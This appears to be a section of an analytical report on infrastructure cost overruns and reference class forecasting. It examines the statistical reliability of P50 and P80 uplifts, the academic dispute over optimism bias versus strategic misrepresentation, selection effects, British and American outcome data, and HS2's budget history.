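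There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.97. First, it is only just below the threshold. If α were 1.05, the mean would be finite, at 21 times m, and at 1.2 it would be six times m. Second, more than half of the projects in the group are in IT, and *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a similar kind of tail for IT projects. The combined figure may therefore describe software better than roads.

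The curve does not fit the Olympics especially well either. Thirteen Games cost more than twice their bids. With an α of 0.97, six or seven of those should have cost more than four times their bids, but only three did. Thirteen cases are too few to show whether the curve fits. The evidence for fat tails is strong, but the evidence that most types of project have no finite average is much weaker.

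### How stable the base rates are

The British figures of 2004 and 2020 show how much a base rate can change when researchers add more projects.

| Type of project | Number of projects | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46, then 355 | 40%, then 19% | 57%, then 60% |
| Roads | 172, then 977 | 15%, then 16% | 32%, then 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34, then 117 | 23%, then 20% | 55%, then 62% |

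For a railway with a base estimate of £100 million, the P50 budget fell from £140 million in 2004 to £119 million in the later data, while the P80 budget rose by only £3 million. Judging by the later data, a promoter who used the 2004 P50 would have had about a 65% chance of staying within budget.

The rail P50 probably fell at least partly because the original 46 railways differed from the ones that researchers added later. A straight line between the 2020 median and P80 suggests that about 35% of railways overran by more than 40%. If so, a random sample of 46 would have a median as high as 40% only about one time in 50, so chance alone probably does not explain the fall.

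The change for roads is easier to trace. In 2004, 128 of the 172 roads in the data were British, compared with 202 of 977 in 2020. The British roads in the newer data have a P80 of 37%, not far above the 2004 figure of 32%, so most of the rise to 47% seems to come from adding foreign roads. The consultants recommended that Britain use its own figures for road costs and traffic, since it has enough projects.

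Better forecasting is a less likely explanation for the changes. Ansar and colleagues found no trend in dam overruns between 1934 and 2007. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian dam, found that dam overruns had stayed constant for 60 years. Flyvbjerg and Bester found no improvement across the eight types of public project they studied.

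Olympic cost overruns show how easily a small sample can suggest an improvement that does not last. Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier (2016), in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*, found that the average overrun had fallen from 166% to 51% after organisers began sharing what they had learned from earlier Games. The study came out before the Rio Games and used a forecast overrun of 51% for them, but the 2024 study puts Rio's overrun at 352%. The 2024 study also found that overruns fell until 2008 and then began rising again.

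Base rates can also depend on how researchers group projects. In the British study, longer transport projects had larger overruns, about 13% for those planned to take three years and 30% for those planned to take ten, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant once the consultants accounted for project type. Dams in North America overran by 11% on average, against 104% elsewhere, yet Ansar and colleagues found no significant regional difference after allowing for factors such as size. A forecaster who used the 11% for a new Canadian dam might therefore be relying on a difference that had little to do with location.

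For rail, the P80 of about 60% is a more reliable guide than the P50, which has already halved once. This is partly luck, since fewer projects lie near a P80 than near a median, which generally makes the P80 harder to estimate.

### How uncertain a P80 is

Even a class of 20 projects, the smallest that Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend, leaves a lot of room for error. If one project in five exceeds the true P80, a random sample of 20 will contain four such projects on average, but the number will range from one to seven in about 96% of samples.

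A forecaster has to estimate the true P80 from the sample alone. With 20 projects, it could be almost as high as the worst overrun on the list or as low as the eighth worst. The table below shows the same calculation for larger samples.

| Projects in the sample | Likely number above the true P80 | Where the true P80 may lie |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 to 7 | Between the worst and 8th-worst overruns |
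| 46 | 4 to 14 | Between the 4th-worst and 15th-worst |
| 355 | 56 to 86 | Roughly between the sample's P76 and P84 |

For the 46 railways of 2004, that range runs from an overrun of about 50% to just over 68%, so the published P80 of 57% was less exact than it looked. The P80 budget for a £400 million tram line could reasonably have been anywhere from £600 million to more than £670 million.

Fat tails make the problem worse because the largest overruns differ widely in size. The 80th-percentile (P80) overrun for the 23 Olympics is 273%, but by the same method, the true figure could be anywhere between 149% and 720%.

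Small samples also tend to make a P80 budget slightly too low. Suppose a forecaster ranks 20 past projects and sets the budget to cover the 16th-lowest overrun, which four of the 20 exceeded. If the new project comes from the same population, its chance of exceeding that budget is 5 in 21, or about 24%, instead of 20%. The new project also has a 1 in 21 chance of doing worse than all 20.

These calculations assume that the past projects are independent random draws from the right class. But researchers can use only projects with surviving records, and several may share a country, a builder or a period of high prices. The real uncertainty is therefore greater than the calculations suggest, especially in a narrow class. The British study includes only six British bridges and tunnels. Their median overrun was 51%, compared with 20% for the whole international group. The consultants found no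 statistically significant difference and recommended using the international figures.

### Estimates from earlier stages

Most of these figures start from the decision to build, but people often need a forecast sooner. British transport projects go through a strategic outline business case, then an outline business case and finally a full business case. The 2020 study gives P80 cost overruns for estimates made at each stage:

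| Type of project | Strategic outline | Outline | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 121% | 77% | 60% |
| Roads | 108% | 64% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 123% | 79% | 62% |
| Buildings | 145% | 101% | 84% |
| Trains and other rolling stock | 125% | 81% | 64% |
| IT | 111% | 60% | 50% |
| Land and property | 116% | 62% | 11% |

In every row except the last, the P80 is exactly 61 points higher at the strategic outline stage than at the full business case, while the medians for those six types do not change. Railways and computer systems face different risks, so separate records of their early estimates would be very unlikely to produce the same gap.

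The consultants attribute the steady medians to planners anchoring on their first estimates and to typical projects changing little in scope. On this account, the projects in the tail are those that change a lot. This could explain why only the higher figures move, but not why they move by the same amount in six different industries.

The most likely explanation is that the consultants added one general adjustment to each type's results. This is an inference, because the study does not describe such a step. It does mention an earlier analysis of the government's portfolio of major projects, which could have supplied the adjustment.

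The figures for time fit the same explanation. For most project types, the P80 delay is 17 points higher at the outline stage than at the full business case, but only 12 points higher at the earlier strategic outline stage. Taken literally, this would mean that the earliest schedules were more reliable than those at the outline stage. An adjustment borrowed from another set of projects could easily produce that result.

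The adjustment also affects the uplifts that promoters apply. The Department for Transport's 2024 rail uplifts match the study's trimmed means for the three stages. The 56% uplift at the earliest stage adds £224 million to the cost of a £400 million railway, £104 million more than the uplift at the full business case. An early estimate probably needs a larger allowance, but if the inference is right, the extra £104 million is not based on data about how early railway estimates turned out.

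## How overruns are measured and why they happen

Past overruns help predict the next project's overrun only if forecasters measure both the same way and the causes of the past overruns still apply. Researchers have argued fiercely about both conditions.

### One tram, nine overruns

In the invented tram line example, the mayor first announced an estimate of £300 million. The estimate had risen to £400 million when the council decided to build the line, and to £450 million by the time it signed the construction contracts. The line cost £500 million in constant prices, or £600 million in the money of the day. Of the £500 million, £40 million paid for two extra stops that the council added during construction. All three estimates in the table are in the prices of the year of approval.

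| Starting point | Estimate | Overrun on the bills as paid (£600m) | In constant prices (£500m) | In constant prices, without the extra stops (£460m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement | £300m | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Decision to build | £400m | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| Contract award | £450m | 33% | 11% | 2% |

The mayor's opponents could say that the tram cost twice what the mayor promised, while the contractor could say that the original design came within 2% of the contract estimate.

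Real projects can show the same pattern. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 projects through Sweden's national investment plans of 2010 to 2022. Estimates rose by an average of 28% when projects moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, but costs rose only 7% between the go-ahead and completion. Most estimates changed little, but a minority of projects with very large increases pulled up the average. Eliasson works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which drafts the plans. Other researchers, however, found that Italian projects had their large overruns during construction.

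The size of an overrun also depends on which price index is used to correct for inflation. Eliasson used an index of construction costs, which rose by about 39% over the three revisions of the Swedish plan, while general prices rose by about 16%. A project whose cost rose exactly in line with construction prices would show no overrun on Eliasson's measure, but an overrun of about 20% if corrected only for general inflation.

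Added scope is harder to account for. The two extra stops gave passengers something the original plan did not include, so it is reasonable to leave them out when judging the original estimate. But if engineers add a substation that the tram needed from the start and record it as a change of scope, leaving it out would hide a forecasting error.

### The dispute over the record

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the findings of Flyvbjerg's group as myths and "fake news". Their main target was the group's 2002 study of 258 transport projects, 86% of which had cost more than estimated. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied point by point in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018).

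Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the 258 projects were not a representative sample, and that the sample should have included 383. The size matters less than they thought, because a random sample of 383 would estimate the share of projects that overrun to within about five percentage points, and one of 258 to within about six. Their stronger objection is that the sample was not random, since the researchers used whatever projects had reliable records. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had acknowledged this in 2002, and that the bias probably made overruns look too small. Well-run projects tend to keep better records, and managers of badly run ones have a motive to withhold theirs.

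That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the bias could run the other way if auditors focus on projects that have gone wrong. The reply also argued that a sample is big enough if its results are statistically significant. This answers the complaint about size but not the one about selection, because a significance test can't show what the missing projects cost. In the larger British sample from 2020, about 70% of rail projects overran, so 86% now looks high, at least for rail.

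The two sides also measured overruns from different starting points. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred the budget at contract award, and argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns because designs change afterwards. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted contract award as the right baseline for judging contractors, but kept the decision to build for judging approvals. The decision to build is the better baseline for a forecaster advising on approval. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also pointed out that in Love's own earlier data, measured from contract award, 55 of 58 Australian projects were over budget.

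A disagreement over another Australian study shows how much the handling of data can affect measured overruns. In 2016 researchers at the Grattan Institute, a think tank, gathered records on 51 transport projects by hand and found that 65% had overrun and the average overrun was 52%. They also used a consultancy's database of 542 projects, in which 34% had overrun and the average was 24%. But they had discarded 56 projects from the database because their overruns were larger than any among the 51, and had assumed that projects with no early cost figures had no early overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited the study as evidence that most projects finish close to their announced cost.

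Flyvbjerg's group called removing the 56 extreme overruns a serious mistake, comparing it to ignoring the biggest earthquakes when designing earthquake-resistant buildings. They were right about the danger, but the trimmed means that Oxford Global Projects produced for the British government two years later also left out the most extreme overruns.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's complaint about closed data is still unresolved. They wanted researchers to publish their data so that others could check the results. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed in principle but said that the organisations supplying the data often insist on confidentiality. They also wrote that they would reject the Grattan Institute's consultancy data because nobody independent had verified it and because consultancies sometimes find what their clients would like to see. The same objection applies to Oxford Global Projects, which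 sells reference class forecasts and holds much of the data behind them. It has a commercial interest in the method, and outsiders cannot fully check its figures, although the figures could still be correct.

### A review from both camps

In late 2025, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues published *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 papers on the method. Its authors have ties to both sides. Chantal Cantarelli co-signed Flyvbjerg's 2018 reply, while Jeffrey Pinto has written with Love and with Lavagnon Ika, a professor of project management in Ottawa and another leading critic.

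They found substantial evidence that the method improves estimates, but considered its psychological basis unsettled. Most of the studies they reviewed treated optimism bias as a plausible cause of overruns, but some found no sign of it and others found pessimism. In one case, researchers who found no optimism attributed the errors to strategic misrepresentation instead, without direct evidence for that either. They also repeat Love's point that psychologists first found optimism bias in individuals doing laboratory tasks, whereas teams estimate the cost of large projects, and colleagues may correct one another's errors.

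Cantarelli and colleagues also doubt that funders will accept uplifts as large as the 68% for a railway at P90 in the 2004 figures. A funder might add only 20% or 30%, which could be too little to cover the likely overrun but enough to make managers less careful.

Final costs reflect the surprises that past projects met, so a statistical record of those costs covers some events that nobody could have foreseen, though not a kind of surprise that no past project has met. Another objection in the review, that such a record covers known risks but not unforeseeable events, is therefore only partly right.

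### Optimism bias and honest error

Suppose that workers digging up a street for a tram line find water pipes that no map shows, and moving them costs £30 million. Love and his colleagues would attribute the overrun to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight. Flyvbjerg's group would reply that tram builders often find unmapped pipes, and that planners keep allowing too little for them. The group calls bias the root cause because it leads planners to underestimate the scope of the work, and the scope then grows during construction and causes the overrun.

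Both descriptions can be true of the same pipes. Calling bias the "root cause" also makes the theory hard to test, because almost any cost that planners failed to allow for can count as evidence of bias. A better test is whether planners had information at the time that should have led them to a higher estimate.

The evidence for optimism bias comes mostly from experiments. In *Delusion and Deception*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe one on anchoring, in which experienced estate agents visited a house and read a booklet about it and its neighbours. The researchers gave the agents different asking prices, up to 11% above or below the real one. The agents' valuations rose and fell with the asking price they had seen, although they insisted it had not influenced them. A project's first estimate could affect its engineers in the same way. The experiment shows that experts can anchor without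 knowing it, but it doesn't show which way they will err, because that depended on whether the asking price was high or low.

Flyvbjerg's group used a statistical argument to rule out honest error. They argued that if estimators simply made mistakes, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, and that the actual imbalance was far too large to be chance. But costs can rise much further than they can fall, so if an engineer always quotes the most likely cost, the estimates will be too low on average even without bias. The Swedish cost changes were lopsided in this way.

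The group also pointed out that estimates had not improved in decades, although people who make honest mistakes should learn from them. This is evidence against honest error as the explanation, but it is not conclusive. Many planners see only a few large projects through to completion, so they have little chance to learn from experience. Early estimates also stay uncertain however much anyone has learned, because engineers have not yet tested the soil or settled the design.

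According to the University of Ottawa, Ika believes that neither incompetence nor faulty planning is enough to explain why projects go wrong. In 2022 he, Love and Pinto argued that bias and error work together. Eliasson reached a similar view from the Swedish plans, adding that politicians choose projects when the costs are still very uncertain, then almost never drop them. Each revision of the plan usually removes fewer than five projects and often none.

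This lock-in can also push costs up. Once a town knows the government will not cancel its bypass, it can demand a tunnel in return for its cooperation, and the planners have less reason to look for a cheaper route. Eliasson therefore considers early commitment the underlying problem. On this view, adding an uplift can correct budgets on average, but the government will still build projects it might have rejected had it known their cost.

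### Strategic misrepresentation

Some of the evidence for deliberate deception comes from planners' own admissions. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed forecasters in the 1980s. One said he had repeatedly raised a project's passenger forecast and lowered its cost estimate to please a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project was built and the forecasts proved wrong, the politician blamed the staff. In later interviews by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi, a planner said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because a high cost reduces the chance of national funding.

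Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wrote that no evidence at all supported deception as a cause. Interviews with planners refute that, but they don't show how common deception is, because planners who agree to talk about it are not a random sample. Wachs therefore claimed more than interviews can prove when he called the abuse nearly universal. He also supervised Flyvbjerg's doctoral studies, as Flyvbjerg discloses, so their work is not wholly independent.

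Economists explain the motive as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has different interests. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a chain of such relationships behind a city tunnel. Taxpayers rely on the state government to spend their money well. The state relies on the city for accurate figures, but the city is competing with other cities for the same funds. The city relies on analysts who want the city to hire them again. In each relationship, the better-informed party benefits from making the cost look low, and the full cost may not have to be paid until after the next election.

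The Sydney Opera House is their clearest example. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, announced a budget of A$7 million and had construction start in 1959, before the drawings were complete. He told his staff to make enough progress that no successor could stop the work. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, at a cost of A$102 million. The usual figure for the overrun, 1,400%, is close to the percentage increase between these two sums without adjusting for inflation.

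Kim Utzon, the architect's son, said that the announced budget was an eighth of the real one. That would put the real budget at A$56 million and the overrun at about 80%, although he called it 100%. He had a reason to defend his father. But if he was right, most of the famous overrun is the difference between the cost the politicians announced and the cost the designers expected, and it is weak evidence of how well anyone could estimate the cost.

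### Selection without bias or lies

Overruns can also appear when every estimator is honest and the estimates are right on average. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that this happens whenever funders are more likely to approve projects that look cheap or beneficial.

Suppose ten projects will each cost £100 million. Their engineers don't know this, and their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of £100 million and a standard deviation of £20 million. About two-thirds of such estimates fall between £80 million and £120 million. The government approves the three projects that look cheapest.

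On average, the three lowest of ten such estimates are about £69 million, £80 million and £87 million. The three approved projects therefore have an average estimate of about £79 million. Each costs £100 million, so together they overrun by about 27%. The seven rejected projects have an average estimate of £109 million and would have cost about 8% less than estimated, but nobody observes these underruns because the projects aren't built.

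The overrun depends on how strict the government is:

| Projects approved out of ten | Average estimate | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £100m | 0% |
| 5 | £85m | 17% |
| 3 | £79m | 27% |
| 1 | £69m | 44% |

The example exaggerates the effect because its projects all cost the same, so their estimates differ only through error. If the true costs also varied by 20%, independently of the errors, the three chosen projects would have an average estimate of about £70 million and an average cost of £85 million. They would overrun by about 22% but still cost £15 million less than the average candidate. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that choosing projects by uncertain forecasts beats choosing at random, provided that better projects tend to get better forecasts. They use this result to answer Flyvbjerg's claim that errors this large make cost-benefit analysis strongly misleading.

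To see whether the effect could matter in practice, they took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as the truth, added random errors, and selected the 100 that then seemed the best value. Errors of plausible size produced large overruns and benefit shortfalls among the chosen projects, and the shortfalls grew as the competition became tougher. Real errors may be larger or smaller than the simulated ones, and nobody can measure them fully because rejected projects never have a final cost.

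Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that promoters deceive, but their result undermines the inference from lopsided errors to bias or lying. This is a strong objection to the statistical argument in Flyvbjerg's 2018 reply, which tests the honest-error explanation against the data without mentioning selection.

Selection alone is unlikely to explain the worst overruns. If three projects in ten are approved, estimates would need a spread of about 50% for selection to produce the 120% average overrun of nuclear power stations. Selection more plausibly explains the overruns of 20% or 30% that are typical of roads and railways. Awarding contracts to the lowest bidder can have the same effect, which economists call the winner's curse, because the lowest bidder has often underestimated the work.

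### What each cause means for the next project

If optimism bias caused past overruns, they should be a sound guide to the next one. People do not choose to be optimistic, so a funder who adds a percentage to their estimates (an uplift) gives them no reason to become more optimistic. This correction would go wrong mainly if estimators improved and the funder kept adding the old percentage.

Past overruns caused by honest error or changing scope can also be used to adjust a new estimate, provided that the past estimates were made at the same stage of design. A Swedish planner who added the 28% growth typical of early planning to the estimate for a project that was ready for construction would set aside far too much money.

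Strategic misrepresentation is different, because promoters can adapt. Suppose a promoter privately expects a tram to cost £560 million and knows that the council will not approve more than £400 million. The promoter submits an estimate of £400 million, and the line overruns by 40%. The council then adds 40% to all future estimates. The next promoter, with an identical tram, submits £286 million, which the uplift raises to £400 million. The council approves it, and the tram overruns the submitted estimate by 96%.

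Cantarelli and colleagues take this danger seriously. They observe that the second tram would eventually join the reference class and raise the uplift, so cutting estimates only once would stop working. But if promoters cut their estimates further each time, the uplift would never catch up. The reviewers recommend that separate teams prepare the estimate and apply the correction. A funder can also compare the tram's estimated cost per kilometre with the final costs of past trams in other cities, which the promoter can't change.

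When overruns arise because governments select the projects that look cheapest, past overruns are a guide to future ones only while competition for funds stays about as tough. In the example of ten projects, a government that approves three can add 27% to every estimate to set aside the right total, £300 million. The same three projects still look cheapest, because every estimate rises by the same percentage. An uplift can change which projects are chosen only if it differs between types of project, for example if it is larger for railways than for roads.

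If the government then approves only one project in ten, adding 27% is not enough. The winning estimate of £69 million becomes a budget of £88 million, and the project still overruns by 14%. Eliasson and Fosgerau warn that funders who respond to overruns by demanding better-looking projects will increase the average error.

Part of the usual overrun comes from competition for money, so the estimate for a proposal that has not yet competed needs a smaller uplift in principle. But most proposals have already been through some selection, because a full traffic forecast for a large project can cost several hundred thousand euros, and somebody usually has to find the idea promising before paying for one.

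## How accurate the forecasts have been

Since 2003, British officials have had to use data from past projects to correct project estimates, so researchers have had time to test whether the corrections work. One test is whether projects stay within the corrected budgets, but a forecaster can pass it just by asking for more money. The other is whether the corrected estimates predict costs better than the original ones.

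### Budgets kept and costs predicted

The ten invented tram lines show the difference. Each had a base estimate of £400 million, and their final costs ranged from £380 million to £880 million. The last column of the table gives the average gap between budget and final cost, whether over or under.

| Uplift | Budget for each line | Lines within budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £400m | 2 of 10 | £134m |
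| 20% (P50) | £480m | 5 of 10 | £106m |
| 50% (P80) | £600m | 8 of 10 | £134m |
| 120% | £880m | 10 of 10 | £350m |

A P80 budget is a limit rather than a prediction, so the fair test is whether about 80% of projects stay within it. The P80 budget here covers eight lines out of ten, as it should, but on average only the P50 is closer to the final cost than the base estimate was. If every project stayed within its P80, the budgets would be too large. A council that gave every line £880 million would never overspend, but its forecasts would be much worse than the planners' own.

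Like any flat uplift, none of these budgets helps anyone pick out the line that will cost £880 million.

### Britain before and after 2003

The best-known evidence that the British policy worked comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which examined 107 large transport projects, 39 in Britain and 68 in the United States. All had won approval after 2003, finished before 2019 and cost more than $100 million. Park measured each overrun in constant prices against the budget at construction approval, including contingency. The British projects overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% before the policy.

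Park took the 38% from Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 public projects, which Edinburgh's tram planners had also relied on, because Britain no longer holds the records of the older projects. That review covered public procurement in general, whereas 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads, which typically overran by less than 38% even in earlier data. In the 2004 data, which were mostly British, half of all roads overran by 15% or less. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from comparing roads with other kinds of project.

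The budgets also changed. Because Park counted contingency as part of the estimate, any uplift a promoter added to the budget would lower the measured overrun. Raising every budget in the older group by 31% would have cut its average overrun from 38% to 5% without changing any project's cost. That would be a real improvement, but only on the first test, and it would require no new skill in telling cheap projects from expensive ones.

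The results are much less impressive on the second test. The British outcomes had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points and ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Mott MacDonald's average does not show how widely the older projects varied, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the spread narrowed.

The budgets look about right. Park treats them as P50s, meaning each project has a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did. If the true chance were 50%, a share at least that high would still occur about one time in ten. The median project finished 5% under budget, which is mild evidence against the fear that managers always spend whatever reserve they have, though a few large overruns pushed the average over budget.

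Because the rules required reference class forecasting, Park assumes that all 39 projects used it. That is doubtful, since the Edinburgh planners dropped their uplift and went back to their own risk analysis.

By contrast, the average overrun on privately financed projects rose from 1% to 9%. Park suggests that private investors had little reason to understate costs in the first place, so there was little to correct. There were only 11 such projects before and eight after, so the rise could just as well be due to chance.

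### Britain and the United States

Costs might have become easier to predict after 2003 for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as better construction methods, so Park compared the British projects with American ones from the same years. American planners had used Monte Carlo simulation of each project's own risks to set budgets that were meant to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of the projects stayed within budget. If the true chance had been 70%, a result that poor would occur about 0.2% of the time, so the American budgets were clearly too small. This is the study's firmest finding, and it matches what happened when Edinburgh's tram planners used the same technique.

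The comparison of average overruns is weaker. American projects overran their P70 budgets by 7.7%, and British projects overran their P50 budgets by 5.3%, a small difference given how widely the results varied. Park then recalculated the British result as if the budgets had been set at P70, about 10% higher, which turned the overrun into an underrun of 4.7%.

Park reports a 3.2% probability of seeing a gap this large if the countries did not differ. The published averages and spreads give that figure only with a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the British projects did worse. A two-sided test gives about 6.5%, and Park's figure for roads alone, which is two-sided, is 8.5%. Neither two-sided result is significant at the usual 5% level. The American outcomes also varied less than the British ones, with a standard deviation of 27 points against 40, so there is no evidence here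 that British planners were better at predicting individual projects.

Both samples leave out abandoned projects and include only fully designed ones. Park notes that much of the cost growth happens earlier, during planning.

Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where politics was the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman disagreed, telling Park in 2015 that it should correct deliberate understatement as well as optimism, provided that independent agencies carried out the check. Park concludes that the results support Kahneman. The results are compatible with his view, but they cannot settle the disagreement because Park did not measure how much of the old error was deliberate.

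### Tests on other roads and projects

A reference class can also show that an estimate needs hardly any correction. Major road projects in Hong Kong pass through three official stages, from Category C to Category A, as their designs mature. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) gives the uplifts needed for a P80 at each:

| Stage | Cost uplift | Time uplift |
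|---|---|---|
| Category C | 44% | 75% |
| Category B | 34% | 53% |
| Category A | 14% | 26% |

At Category A the P50 cost uplift was −1%, so the typical final cost was almost exactly the estimate. A Hong Kong official who used the British P80 uplift for roads, 47%, at that stage would have set aside more than three times the necessary allowance. Schedule estimates were less reliable than cost estimates throughout. These figures describe how past estimates turned out, not whether later projects did better once officials began using the uplifts.

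Most other tests of the method use finished projects. The researcher makes a forecast using only data that would have been available at the time, then compares it with the actual cost. Park counts a 2010 study of an Australian state road authority by Li Liu, George Wehbe and Jonathan Sisovic among these tests, and considers them of limited value because the projects had already won approval and funding. For measuring predictive accuracy, though, they have an advantage over Park's own design. The forecast did not exist when the money was spent, so it could not have encouraged higher spending by enlarging the budget. But these tests cannot show how promoters would have behaved if they had known that someone would correct their figures.

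In a 2019 case study of cost estimation on a public megaproject, Tim Themsen argued that reference class forecasting was inaccurate. A single case can show how a forecast went wrong, such as through a poor choice of past projects, but not how often such forecasts go wrong. The same limit applies to the most expensive British project to use the method.

### A railway priced before its design

High Speed 2 (HS2) was to run from London to Birmingham and on to Manchester and Leeds. The government cancelled the northern parts in 2023, leaving only Phase One, between London and the West Midlands. Government-owned HS2 Ltd is building it for the Department for Transport.

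HS2's planners took an outside view at the start, but they were misled because they used the wrong reference class. In 2010 the department chose 2026 as the opening date, partly by looking at how long other infrastructure programmes had taken. *High Speed Two* (2020), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, points out that HS2 was far larger than those programmes and had many more interdependent parts.

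The first cost estimates for HS2 had little design behind them. James Stewart later reviewed the project independently for the transport secretary, and his *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (2025) puts the design at about 4% complete in 2013. That year the department published a business case costing Phase One at £22 billion in 2011 prices. It then asked Parliament for the power to build the line, through a bill that fixed the requirements so early that engineers could no longer trade speed or capacity for a lower cost. According to *What went wrong with HS2* (2025), the estimate for Phase One in constant 2022 prices more than doubled before main construction began, from £21.6 billion in 2012 to £46.3 billion in 2020.

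To bring its April 2017 base estimate for Phase One within the available funding, HS2 Ltd took off £4.9 billion for efficiencies, design changes and lower prices. It had ideas about where to find these savings but never turned them into a programme of work. The parts of the railway with the largest assumed savings later had significant cost increases.

HS2 Ltd then added £7 billion for contingency, or 37% of the costs still to come. It had calculated this amount with a detailed method meant for projects at a much later stage of design. By October 2019 the estimate before contingency had risen from £20.6 billion to £30.7 billion in 2015 prices. This increase of about £10 billion was larger than the contingency, and the main works had not yet started. The National Audit Office concluded that if HS2 Ltd had assumed no savings and included a suitable contingency, its forecast two years earlier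 would have been comparable with the 2019 figure.

The auditors gave several other reasons for the rise:

- **Specification.** The line was to carry 18 trains an hour to and from London, compared with two to six on a typical European high-speed line.
- **Ground conditions.** HS2 Ltd had to guess at them in 2017 because it did not yet have the legal power to carry out detailed surveys.
- **Promises made in Parliament.** HS2 Ltd had allowed £245 million for commitments to people affected by the line. Its later analysis suggested £1.2 billion.

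The schedule forecast was also too optimistic. In 2017 HS2 Ltd was 80% confident that the railway would open in stages from 2026. Less than two years later it told the department that no trains would run in 2026.

### The forecast of April 2020

Before committing to build HS2, the Department for Transport asked for an outside view. Its *Full business case HS2 Phase One*, from April 2020, explains that Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy behind the 2020 British uplifts, had compared HS2 with 526 past projects. The department relied mainly on the resulting forecast to set the budget and used HS2 Ltd's own risk analysis as a supplement.

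The estimate before uplifts was £35 billion in 2019 prices. The consultants' uplifts applied only to money not yet spent, which the business case calls "costs to go". The P50 uplift was about 18%, or £5 billion, bringing HS2 Ltd's target to £40 billion. The P75 uplift was about 37%, or £10 billion, bringing the total funding envelope to £45 billion. The government kept control of the £5 billion between the target and the envelope. The department considered it uneconomic to set aside any more.

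The £10 billion P75 allowance is 37% of about £27 billion, so HS2 Ltd must already have spent roughly £8 billion of the £35 billion estimate. The allowance was only 29% of the whole estimate.

In some ways this was a model use of the method. The forecast came from outside the project, it shaped the budget as well as the economic appraisal, and the builder did not control the whole reserve. But the uplift was modest for a railway. In the 2020 study for the British government, the P80 uplift for rail was 60%. Applying that to the £27 billion still to be spent would have given a budget of about £51 billion.

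### What the railway is now expected to cost

In May 2026 the government announced that Phase One would cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. Nobody should set those figures beside the £45 billion of 2020, because they combine past spending in the money of the day with future spending in 2025 prices. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) gives HS2 Ltd's conversion to 2019 prices, which is £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion. With the intermediate estimates that Stewart reports, this gives a series in one price base:

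| Date | Figure | Cost in 2019 prices |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Estimate before contingency | £35bn |
| April 2020 | Target for HS2 Ltd (P50) | £40bn |
| April 2020 | Funding envelope (P75) | £45bn |
| November 2023 | Department's range | £45bn–£54bn |
| November 2023 | HS2 Ltd's range | £49bn–£57bn |
| June 2024 | HS2 Ltd's interim range, which the department disputed | £54bn–£66bn |
| May 2026 | Joint estimate | £70.9bn–£82.2bn |

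The latest cost range is 58% to 83% above the funding envelope. The consultants applied their 37% uplift to the £27 billion of costs not yet spent. Measured from that same base, the overrun is about 130% to 175%.

The forecasts of the opening dates were off by less. In 2020 the department used a reference class forecast and a risk analysis to estimate that trains between west London and Birmingham would start between 2029 and 2033, and the full service from Euston, in central London, between 2031 and 2036. The new ranges are 2036 to 2039 and 2040 to 2043, both entirely later than the old ones.

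HS2 Ltd attributes 34% of the project's cost growth since 2020 to inflation, 32% to underestimation, 23% to inefficient delivery and 11% to changes of scope. The National Audit Office has not audited these figures. "Changes of scope" is a misleading label, because HS2 Ltd defines them as necessary works that the original scope had missed. Excluding inflation, about two-thirds of the growth came from work that the planners had missed or priced too low, and about one-third from inefficient delivery.

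### Too small an allowance or too low a base

Stewart blames the percentiles. Given how often large projects overrun, he considers P50 overly optimistic for HS2 Ltd's target and P75 optimistic for the government's total, and suggests P70 and P95 instead. He also objects to using the same percentile for parts of a project at different stages, such as tunnels under contract and signalling that engineers have yet to design. He thinks budgets that soon become unrealistic do further harm because people stop taking the performance targets seriously.

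Exceeding a P75 does not prove that the forecast was wrong, since this should happen one time in four. Even a higher percentile might not have covered the current estimate. The business case does not give the P95 for the 526 projects, but the British rail uplift for a P90 in 2004 was 68%, which would have raised the envelope to about £53 billion. Reaching even the lower end of the current estimate would have required an uplift of more than 130%.

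A larger reserve might also have raised the cost. Stewart reports that officials did not trust HS2 Ltd to control its spending if it received more money.

Alexander Budzier (2026) replied on the Institution of Civil Engineers' blog. He accepts that Stewart's criticism of the percentiles was fair, but thinks Stewart missed the deeper problem, which was the £35 billion starting estimate. In his view, immature designs, long lists of exclusions and hopeful assumptions had already made that estimate too low, and no percentage added on top could correct it. Budzier heads Oxford Global Projects and says openly that it supplied the forecast, so he was defending his own company's work.

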